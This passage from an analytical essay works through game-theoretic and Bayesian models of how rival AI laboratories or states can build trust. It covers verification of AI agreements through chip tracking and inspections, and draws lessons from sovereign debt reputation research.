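In a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concluded from the separating equilibrium that benign states can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst, disagree. They argue that a gesture safe enough for a frightened benign state to make is also safe enough for a hostile state to fake, so any gesture that would distinguish the two is too dangerous for the benign state.

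Within the model, Kydd is right. The upper limit, 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*), is above the lower limit, 2*t*, whenever *t* is more than zero, so there are always some stakes at which only benign players cooperate. Hostile players don't cooperate at those stakes because they would give up a chance of exploitation that benign players don't value.

But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. When *t* is one third, α can lie between 0.67 and 2, but it must lie between 0.20 and 0.25 when *t* is 0.1, and between 0.10 and about 0.11 when *t* is 0.05. At a *t* of 0.05, negotiators would have to find a first agreement worth about a tenth of the final one, and both sides would have to value it almost identically. Kydd's guarantee is of little practical use to governments that can't measure stakes so precisely.

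The lower limit also qualifies the common advice to begin with small steps. If each side gives the other a one in three chance of being benign, the first agreement must matter at least two thirds as much as the final one before hostile players stop pretending to be benign. Small steps fully reveal who is hostile only when the parties trust each other very little, because a hostile player who doubts it will find anyone to exploit later has little reason to wait.

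### The laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 subjects, who produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer paired subjects at random and assigned each a type. It told them their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes multiplier was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The first two amounts were reversed for hostile players. After seeing the first move, each subject guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were, earning $0.50 if the guess was correct.

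The design favoured cooperation. Yoder and Haynes added the two higher levels of trust because subjects in early trials at the lowest level had cooperated far less than the model predicted. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round.

As Kydd expected, cooperation at higher stakes was stronger evidence that a player was benign. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, as they would be if the three levels were used equally, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios of just under 1.5 and about 5.5. With A's prior of 0.6, the low-stakes signal would raise the estimate to about 0.69 and the high-stakes signal to about 0.89. One quarter's ordinary compliance in the running example, with a ratio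 of 1.58, is therefore about as informative as the lowest-stakes signal in the laboratory. The subjects' confidence in a partner also rose more after cooperation at high stakes.

Few benign players risked sending the most informative signals, so those signals were not the most useful. Across all levels of trust, benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when α was intermediate and least often when it was at its lowest or highest, as the model implies.

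However, cooperation was much rarer than predicted. The rate among benign pairs peaked at just over 40% when α was 0.6. Even under the highest prior trust, it peaked at 54%. Under low prior trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes, between 0.4 and 1. Some of these failures were expected, because the model predicts only mixed behaviour at 0.4 and 0.6 for that level of trust, but at 0.8 and 1 it predicts that every benign pair will cooperate.

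To check whether benign players defected because they correctly expected others to defect, Yoder and Haynes worked out when cooperating would have paid more, given how the other subjects actually behaved. Benign players still defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in those conditions. With high trust and α at 0.6, for example, they could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from defecting.

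Aversion to risk may explain some of this, but the defectors also judged their partners less accurately, and some lost money because they underrated good evidence. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate of the probability that the partner was benign by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for benign players who had cooperated themselves.

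The experiment supports Kydd's mechanism, since subjects did learn more from costlier cooperation, but not his guarantee of reassurance, which a low prior hindered much more than he had claimed. Offensive realism describes how some subjects behaved. However, the results don't support its claim that anarchy forces every rational state to assume the worst, because many subjects took the risk of cooperating and those who refused were often wrong to do so. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of particular people. A laboratory or government should therefore care who makes its estimates, since two analysts may draw different lessons from the same act of compliance.

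Almost all the subjects were undergraduates, and officials may behave differently. Yoder and Haynes cite research by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) in which students and military officers made different choices and gathered different amounts of information. If officials reason more carefully than students, the directional results should hold for them too, but their rates of cooperation might be closer to the model's predictions.

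The setting was also unlike a real rivalry. Subjects knew the true prior and the exact payoffs, and they saw every move without error, which should have made learning easier than it is for A. But they could not talk to each other, they met a random partner in each game, and they played for about a dollar. The experiment is less useful for estimating how often two governments would succeed than for showing that costlier cooperation persuades people more.

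### Rivals that gain power or change

Unlike the players in Kydd's game, rivals in AI don't know from the start how much the second round matters, and the later prize could be enormous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might assure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive government would see so much to gain from a decisive advantage that it would behave well until it had one. In Kydd's terms, a larger prize in the second round lowers α, and once α falls below 2*t*, hostile players start to pretend, so the same test can stop separating the types.

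Yoder makes a similar argument about rising states. A weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while stronger states can still obstruct its rise. His example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with US-led institutions could have come from a friendly state or from a hostile one waiting to grow stronger. For A, a laboratory's restraint is therefore weaker evidence when it trails the leaders than when it is about to overtake them.

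Patell and Guest also point out that a state's type can change, because new people take office and those already there change their minds. In the running example, suppose B's leadership has a one in ten chance of changing each quarter, and A would give any new leadership a 0.6 chance of being reliable. After an act of compliance, A should start the next quarter with trust of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.69. After a breach, it should start with about 0.20 instead of 0.16. The adjustment is small over one quarter, but it accumulates, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

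A's conduct may also change B's preferences. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models states whose preferences can shift through contact with others. In this model, a benign state has a reason to cooperate first, and even to keep cooperating after a bad signal, because this may win the other state over. Two benign states can still end up in conflict, through mechanisms that the standard models leave out.

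A does not need to become certain of B. Patell and Guest note that a modest gain in an adversary's confidence might be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. By the odds form, a player who gives its rival a one in three chance of being benign, and will cooperate only if that chance reaches one half, needs evidence twice as likely to come from a benign rival as from a hostile one. A player who starts at one in ten needs evidence nine times as likely, which is stronger than even the costliest signal tested in the laboratory.

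## Allowing for what verification misses and what it changes

A rarely sees for itself whether B kept its promise. It gets reports from inspectors, satellite analysts or informants, who miss some breaches and occasionally report one that never happened. A report is weaker evidence than seeing the conduct directly, so A should revise its estimate less in response. A also has to allow that B may have complied only because A was checking.

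### What a report is worth

Suppose A's checks detect half of all breaches and produce a false alarm in 2% of the quarters in which B complies. As in the running example, the prior is 0.6, and the compliance rate is 0.95 for a reliable rival and 0.60 for an opportunist.

A reliable rival breaches with probability 0.05, and the checks detect half of those breaches. It complies with probability 0.95, and the checks falsely report a breach in 2% of those cases. The chance of a reported breach from a reliable rival is therefore 0.025 + 0.019, or 0.044. For an opportunist, the same calculation gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 0.212. The likelihood ratio is 0.044 ÷ 0.212, or about 0.21, so a reported breach lowers A's estimate of the probability that B is reliable from 0.60 to about 0.24. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.956 ÷ 0.788, or about 1.21, and raises the estimate only to about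 0.65.

If A had seen B's conduct directly, the two figures would have been 0.16 and 0.70. The gap widens over time. Four clean quarterly reports should raise A's trust to 0.76, but if A treats them as four proven acts of compliance, its trust will rise to 0.90. Even 0.76 is too high if the checks always miss the same thing. If inspectors never enter one of B's buildings, for example, every report leaves that building out, so the fourth report adds much less evidence than the first.

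A may also want to know whether the reported breach happened at all. Before the report, A put the probability of a breach at 0.19. At that rate, checks detect a real breach in 9.5% of quarters and raise a false alarm in about 1.6%, so about one report in seven is false. If B is reliable, 43% of the reports against it are false, because it rarely commits a breach.

A second, independent check of the same quarter changes the estimate more if it confirms the first. A second report of a breach lowers the estimate from 0.24 to 0.16, as if A had seen the breach directly. If the second check finds nothing, the estimate rises only to 0.29, because the check misses half of all real breaches.

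| Breaches detected | False alarms | Probability that B is reliable after a clean report | After a reported breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The last two rows end at the same figure because the weight of a reported breach depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is five to one in both. The weight of a clean report depends mostly on the detection rate. A government that wants to rely on clean reports should therefore spend money on catching more breaches, and one that expects to act on reported breaches should also spend money on reducing false alarms.

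### How inspection changes the conduct it measures

Inspection raises the opportunist's 0.60 chance of complying because it makes cheating riskier. Suppose A introduces perfect inspection, with no missed breaches and no false alarms, and the opportunist responds by complying 94% of the time. A's trust that B will comply next quarter rises from 0.81 to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.95. But when A sees B comply, the likelihood ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.94, so A's estimate that B is reliable stays at about 0.60.

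The table shows the trade-off, including an intermediate case in which inspection only partly deters the opportunist. In all three rows, A sees B's conduct correctly.

| Chance that an opportunist complies | A's trust before the quarter | Probability that B is reliable after compliance | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

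Inspection that deters well makes compliance more common and therefore weaker evidence that a rival is reliable. A breach also becomes weaker evidence of opportunism, because the opportunist now breaches almost as rarely as the reliable rival and most of the remaining lapses could be accidents. But if inspectors find a hall full of chips that B left out of its declaration, A should use the probabilities for that kind of conduct, not for breaches in general, because a reliable rival would hardly ever do this.

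A therefore needs to estimate both its confidence in the arrangement, which is the chance that B complies while the inspectors remain (here 0.95), and its confidence in B, which is the chance that B would comply without them. After two years of perfect compliance under perfect inspection, the probability that B is reliable has risen only to 0.62. If the inspectors then leave, and an opportunist would return to its old habits, A's trust drops to 0.82, almost exactly where it began. Two years of compliance without deterrence would have raised it to 0.94.

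The distinction matters whenever a party considers relaxing its checks. In the model by Perret and colleagues, the trusting player starts to check less once its partner has cooperated often enough. That rule is sound if the partner would also have cooperated under lighter checking, but if heavy checking produced the cooperation, the partner's record is a poor reason to check less.

### Whether enforcement prevents trust from growing

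Experiments on contracts between people and firms have raised the same problem. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *doing away with lawyers* describes two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and keep it, their chief executives come to trust each other. If they sign a formal contract, each company attributes the other's restraint to the contract. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan designed an experiment to simulate this situation. Lumineau (2017) cites their 2002 article for the view that contracts diminish trust.

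By the arithmetic above, the companies are right to learn little from compliance under contract. Because the contract makes restraint uninformative, each company's belief about the other's type should stay where it was, and a manager who concludes that the rival has no goodwill has gone beyond the evidence.

Enforcement may also change the party it applies to. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing body of research finding that enforcing cooperation can weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. In the running example, this would lower the reliable rival's rate of compliance. If the rate fell from 0.95 to 0.90 under perfect inspection, A's trust would be 0.92 instead of 0.95, still well above the 0.81 A had without inspection. The loss of motivation would have to be much larger for A to do better without inspection, but it would harm A later if the inspectors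 left and the motivation did not return.

Lumineau cites other research which finds that contracts instead help trust by encouraging the first acts of cooperation, and argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because each concerns part of a larger process. Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest that verification's main role in an agreement on superintelligence could be to establish initial trust between states, which would then reinforce itself as each state saw the other observe the treaty.

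Whether this works depends on which payoff table the parties face. In the stag hunt, A holds back if its trust is above one half, and so does B. Suppose both start with trust of 0.4 because each fears that the other will train out of fear. Inspectors raise both figures above one half, so both sides hold back. After the inspectors leave, each side still prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to, and the period of mutual restraint has given it a reason to expect that. These changed expectations are enough to sustain restraint, even if neither side has learned anything about the other's type.

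In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection can curb the temptation to train by making cheating less worthwhile, but the temptation returns when the inspectors leave. Only the prospect of losing later cooperation could then keep the parties complying. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if B has reasons to comply that outlast the checks. The contract research describes what happens when an observer can't tell whether B has such reasons.

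A has the same difficulty, because B complies under inspection in both games. A can learn more by reducing the checks gradually, beginning with the promises whose breach would harm A least. The test is imperfect because a patient opportunist will behave well while the stakes are low, as in Kydd's reassurance game. A can also look at conduct that the checks never covered. If B reports an accident that no inspector would have found, deterrence can't explain the report, so it is evidence about B itself.

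### What AI verification could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into two tasks. A has to verify that the computing B declares is what B says it is, and that B is not doing large-scale computing it hasn't declared. A clean report on the first task gives A no direct assurance about the second.

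**Data centres and chips.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. A chip could later confirm its approximate location by replying to signals from a network of servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

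*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to identify the facilities that house 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though ownership does not establish where a chip is. It was looking only for large facilities, so a government with intelligence agencies and access to sales records should do better.

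Inspectors can use compute accounting to check whether a site could have hosted a forbidden training run. They first calculate how much work the site's chips could have done. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days, for example, provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If B can prove what 95% of those hours were for, 1.08 million remain unexplained. If the forbidden run would need at least five million, it can't have happened there, though A still has to add up the unexplained hours at B's other sites.

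It is hard to prove what the explained hours were used for. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results, but they would need a computing cluster that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without such trusted hardware. These records would provide raw evidence of what a known cluster did, but would not cover undeclared computing.

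If B promises not to release a model that fails a safety test, A needs to know that B tested the same model it later released. Secure areas of a chip can run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that current versions of this technology on AI chips do not support work spread across many chips, which is how laboratories train their largest models. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is immature. A could therefore be sure that B ran the right test on the right model and still not know whether the model is safe.

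Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal breaches of almost any promise, including breaches at undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that states could set them up with little preparation but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' view seems safer for setting a detection rate, since nobody can count the breaches that staff never reported.

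The ratings in the table are mostly Ansari's, with Baker and colleagues' assessment of the devices attached to chips and of whistleblowers.

| Means | What it could show | Readiness | What it may miss or reveal late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Which chips are there and whether they are switched off | Ready now | Work done between visits |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and heavy, sustained use | Ready now for rough detection | What the machines are computing |
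| Chip registries and location checks | Where new chips go | Near term | Chips that B acquired before the registry began |
| Recording devices and sensors attached to chips | Whether declared work matches actual work | Unsolved technical problems | Sites without the devices |
| Counters on chips and proofs of training | How much computing a chip did and how B trained a model | Needs research and development | A run that ended before the audit |
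| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach | Ready now, effectiveness unclear | Breaches known to few people |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature. He cites one estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. A laboratory or government that wants an agreement soon would mostly have to rely on in-person inspections.

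*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that enforcing export controls would test verification methods for later AI agreements, and describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established. The test would be useful but partial, because an exporter checking where its chips went doesn't need to know what they computed.

### Error rates that nobody has measured

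A's calculation needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and for most AI verification neither exists. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would falsely indicate AI training. He cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to mislead them. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed breaches and how many were false alarms.

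Even a small error rate per workload can be too high. Suppose B runs 100 permitted workloads in a quarter, and the classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, B will almost certainly face at least one false alarm. Keeping the quarterly false-alarm rate at the 2% in the running example would require a classifier that wrongly flags only about one permitted workload in 5,000. Real inspectors would investigate a flag before reporting a breach, so the false-alarm rate would depend largely on how well they investigated.

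Detection rates also depend on the size of the breach. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a security device that would sit beside each AI chip and certify what the chip had done. They propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and the chance would be lower if fewer were compromised. This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised device they examine.

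A would also have to trust the device, which one of its rivals might have designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc supply its own security processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. Either approach would give A better grounds for the detection rate it assumes than the manufacturer's word.

Several independent checks can make up for the weakness of each. Baker and colleagues describe their three technical methods, together with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, as six largely independent layers. If each layer had the 50% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate of the running example, all six would miss the same breach only one time in 64. However, a rival that complied would face at least one false alarm in 11% of quarters. Six clean reports would raise A's estimated probability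 that B is reliable to 0.70, practically as high as direct observation would.

With six layers, A has to judge by the number of alarms. A real breach would set off three on average, so one alarm alongside five clean reports is slightly more likely if B complied than if it breached. That result should leave A's estimate at about 0.61, while three alarms should lower it to 0.16. A government that treated any single alarm as proof would be misled more often as it added sensors. These figures assume that the layers make independent errors, but the layers that monitor known chips would all miss an undeclared site.

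Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as AI training needs less computing. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but a dangerous model could then be trained at smaller sites that are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Monitoring a declared chip doesn't become harder in this way. A should therefore keep separate detection rates for declared and undeclared sites. Suppose its inspectors detect 90% of breaches at declared sites and 10% at undeclared ones. Its overall rate is 50% only if breaches are split evenly between the two, and good inspection of declared sites makes that unlikely.

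### Breaches that come to light too late

A late finding can still help A assess B, but it may not protect A in time. Suppose B secretly begins a three-month training run in April and A receives its inspectors' report at the end of June, when the model already exists. If the 50% detection rate for a quarter comes from a constant chance of discovery each day, the chance of discovery in the first month is only 21%. A should use the 50% figure to update its estimate of B. If A needs two months' warning to respond, it should use the 21% figure to judge how well inspections protect it.

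Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this warning time shrinks. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause the development of their most capable AI for 36 months. The visible gap between them stays the same during the pause, but both keep installing computing capacity, which doubles every six months. If the country behind starts a secret programme on the first day, it needs 12 months to match the leader's paused model. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months because it has more computers, and if it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7.

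In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undiscovered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and a race is worth 1.0. If cheating is discovered in time, a race follows. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice when the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Verification can deter a rival long before it is reliable enough to give much reassurance, since at that threshold a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

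Inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32% in a shorter time, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, before monitoring costs. By Gan's figures, adequate monitoring costs each country about 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years, which is more than the gain. The agreement can last until month 18.9.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
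|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The country behind has as much research computing as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader in his main example would still reach the final level of capability first. The mechanism is more reliable than the dates. If computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a detection rate that was high enough in the first year may be too low in the second, even though the inspectors are just as competent.

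Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would cheat if it could do so undetected. In that case, trust can never replace verification, although Katzke and Futerman hope it will, and verification must become more intensive as the pause goes on. If the parties are in a stag hunt, they need less deterrence, but a shrinking warning time could still frighten one of them into moving first.

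The model assumes that every finding is true. At the running example's false-alarm rate of 2% per quarter, a country that complied for 18 months would still have an 11% chance of being falsely accused. If its rival then restarted development at once, as countries in the model do, the false accusation would end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### Why rivals refuse inspection

Better inspection would solve many of these problems if states accepted it. Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2020 article in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector checking that a base has no forbidden missiles will also see which weapons are there. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, states may prefer to pay for an arms race.

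The stag hunt payoffs show how this can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to B and a race is worth 1, so B will reject any inspection that exposes secrets worth more than two points. If A's trust stays below one half under every inspection that B would accept, A will train, and so will B, even if neither is an opportunist.

AI data centres contain many such secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*) warn that inspectors could learn what hardware a rival has installed, how it protects that hardware and where the weaknesses are. A laboratory also has commercial secrets, and would be admitting inspectors who answer to its competitors. The assessors Amodei wants to place inside laboratories would ease that worry, because they would report to a regulator.

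Vaynman and Volpe argue that the trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and a state uses it throughout its economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI meets both conditions, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. States could also train such models in separate buildings from the ones that run their military systems. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this argument weakens if training a dangerous model comes to need less computing or if developers can spread the work over many sites.

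Instruments that reveal less would ease the conflict. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let rivals fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Devices that confirm only the size of a training run would apply the same idea to data centres, but Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying the use of computing hardware as still nascent. The inspections that states could begin soonest also expose the most. Gan does not account for this exposure, since he counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. If the loss of secrets doubled the burden of monitoring on each country, the agreement in his main example could never begin.

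Secrecy also makes a refusal harder for A to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Suppose a reliable B would refuse a surprise visit two times in ten and an opportunist five times in ten. A refusal then lowers A's estimate that B is reliable from 0.60 to 0.38. But if the site also holds military systems, a reliable B might refuse four times in ten, and the estimate should fall only to 0.55. A can then offer B a less intrusive check that would still settle the matter. A reliable B with secrets to protect has reason to accept, so secrecy is a less likely explanation for a second refusal.

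## Explaining why a rival complied or broke its word

Suppose laboratory A's inspectors confirm that laboratory B began a training run their agreement forbids. How far A should trust B's next promise depends on why B broke this one. If B trained because a third laboratory was about to overtake it, A can expect B to keep similar promises when that pressure is absent. If B already had a comfortable lead, A has little reason to rely on any promise B makes. Compliance needs explaining too, since B may have given up almost nothing by holding back.

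Researchers disagree about how observers form an attribution, which is their explanation for someone's conduct. Some think observers consider how hard the promise was to keep, while others think observers are swayed by whether they liked what happened.

### What investors learn from debtors

The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) developed the first account from three centuries of lending to foreign governments. A government's promise to repay foreign lenders is much like the promises between AI rivals, because no court can reliably enforce it. Investors can't see how much a government values its credit, so they infer it from whether the government pays and how difficult paying was at the time. They change their minds when the government acts differently from what they expected in the circumstances. Paying during a slump can therefore improve a government's reputation a good deal, while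 paying during a boom, when nearly everyone pays, hardly affects it.

Tomz distinguishes three types of borrower:

- A stalwart pays in good times and bad.
- A fair-weather pays in good times but usually defaults in bad ones.
- A lemon often defaults even in good times.

The opportunist of the running example could be either of the last two. A borrower's type can also change over time.

Interest rates in 1872 fit the theory well. Among 30 governments that Tomz compared, those with good repayment records paid about 5.5%, while past defaulters and first-time borrowers paid more than 8%. Much of the gap remained after he controlled for their debts and export earnings. The first-time borrowers had broken no promise, but they paid more because investors did not yet know which type they were.

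Defaulters also found it hard to borrow at all. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece raised a new loan while still in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia. Tomz found surprisingly little evidence that creditors threatened force, imposed trade sanctions or colluded to shut defaulters out, which suggests that investors were judging risk rather than punishing defaulters.

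Studies disagree about how long a default raises a government's borrowing costs. Gill's *Rethinking sovereign default* reviews research in which the effect soon fades, and notes that some policymakers seem unconcerned about it. *Default Premium*, which uses much broader data than earlier studies, finds a larger and more persistent cost. Between 1870 and 1938, governments returning to the market after a default paid an average of 2.5 percentage points more than their finances alone would explain, and still paid about 1.5 points more five years later. Between 1970 and 2011, the premium was about 4 points at first and 2 points after five years. It was higher for governments that had stayed in default longer, according to a VoxEU column on the same research.

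Investors would charge a higher interest rate after a default even if they ignored the circumstances. Dias, Richmond and Wang found better evidence that investors consider excuses by studying how soon defaulters regained normal access to credit. Half of all defaulters still lacked it seven years after the default ended, but half of those that had suffered a natural disaster regained it within three years.

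A drought or an earthquake is a clear excuse, but most circumstances are harder to classify. Gill cites work by Tomz and Mark Wright showing that governments often default when economic conditions should allow them to pay. In their data, national output was below its trend at the start of only about 60% of defaults. Either many governments are lemons, which default even in good times, or output is a poor measure of how hard it was to pay. Gill also cites historical research showing that creditors reacted very differently to the same default, even when it was an outright repudiation such as Soviet Russia's in 1918. Observers who agree on the facts may therefore still disagree about whether the debtor had an excuse.

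### Easy times and hard times

The difference that circumstances make can be large. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be any of the three types, and expects each to comply in a given quarter with these probabilities:

| Type | Complies in easy times | Complies in hard times |
|---|---|---|
| Stalwart | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fair-weather | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Lemon | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With equal priors, A finds the probability that B is a given type by dividing that type's probability of the observed conduct by the total for all three types. If B complies in hard times, the probability that it is a stalwart is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.10), or about 0.70. The next table gives the other cases and A's trust that B will comply in the following quarter, which depends on whether that quarter is easy or hard.

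| What A observes | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon | Trust if next quarter is easy | Trust if next quarter is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Compliance in hard times | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Compliance in easy times | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Breach in hard times | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Breach in easy times | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

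After a breach, the probability that B is a stalwart falls to 0.03 whether times were easy or hard. Even if A fully accepts B's excuse, it only raises the probability that B is a fair-weather type rather than a lemon. In the stag hunt, where A holds back if its trust exceeds one half, A can still make another agreement after a breach in hard times if the next quarter looks easy, but not after a breach in easy times.

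A can read too much into a long record of easy compliance. After B complies in eight easy quarters, A can be almost certain that B is not a lemon, but there is still a 44% chance that B is a fair-weather type. A's trust that B would comply in a hard quarter is then about 0.66, lower than the 0.74 it would reach after seeing B comply in a single hard quarter.

A laboratory has a strong incentive to break a promise when breaking it would bring an unusually large gain or keeping it an unusually large loss. The clearest case is when a competitor is about to overtake it. Investors might also be threatening to withdraw unless it releases a better model, or its government might be demanding one for military use. The incentive is weak when the laboratory has a clear lead or had planned no large training run anyway. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model until 2027 would therefore be stronger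 evidence of its character if a competitor was about to pass it than if none was close.

A can see a competitor's new model, but only B may know of a threat from its investors, and B has every reason to mention such a threat after a breach. Suppose A thought it equally likely that the quarter was easy or hard, whatever B's type. A breach then raises the probability that times were hard to 0.71, because breaches are more common in hard times. The probability that B is a lemon is 0.65, between the two figures in the table. A risks misjudging B if it fully accepts or fully dismisses B's account of the pressure without evidence. It would do better to decide in advance what counts as a hard quarter, for instance one in which a third laboratory has released a model that beats B's best on tests A and B have agreed to.

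### Welcome and unwelcome conduct

Tomz's logic implies that an observer should give B credit for unexpected restraint. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer doubted that governments do this. He was writing about reputations for resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a crisis, and argued that observers attribute unwelcome acts to a rival's character and welcome ones to its circumstances. Only acts attributed to character can affect a reputation.

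Allies and adversaries want different things in a crisis, so they should explain the same act differently:

| Act | How an ally explains it | How an adversary explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The state stands firm | Circumstance, so it gains no reputation for resolve | Character, so it may gain a reputation for resolve |
| The state backs down | Character, so it may gain a reputation for weakness | Circumstance, so it gains no reputation for weakness |

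If this is right, a state that fights to prove its resolve wastes its effort. Its allies will assume it had no choice, and its adversaries would not have thought it weak for giving way. Mercer tested the idea on the crises over Morocco and Bosnia in the decade before 1914 and concluded that adversaries seldom took a retreat as a sign of weak character. They had some reason for caution, since Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, when it was still recovering from its defeat by Japan, but mobilised over Serbia in 1914.

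The theory changes when A applies it to promises instead of crises. An ally and an adversary disagree about whether they want B to stand firm, but both usually want B to keep its agreements with them. Each should therefore attribute B's compliance to circumstance and its breaches to character, which would make a reputation for compliance possible to lose but very hard to earn.

In the running example, such an observer would keep its estimate of the probability that B is reliable at 0.60 after a quarter of compliance and lower it to 0.16 after a breach. The observer expects compliance with probability 0.81, so its average estimate after one quarter would be 0.81 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.16, or about 0.52. Under Bayes' rule, the average would stay at 0.60. Such an observer will therefore lose trust over time even in a rival that behaves exactly as it expected.

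Critics have attacked the theory from two sides. Shannon and Dennis (2007), in *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, examine how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. They argue that a welcome retreat can create a reputation for weakness, and that motivated bias kept shows of firmness from creating a reputation for resolve. For the militants, whether an act fitted their existing beliefs about the enemy mattered more than whether they liked it.

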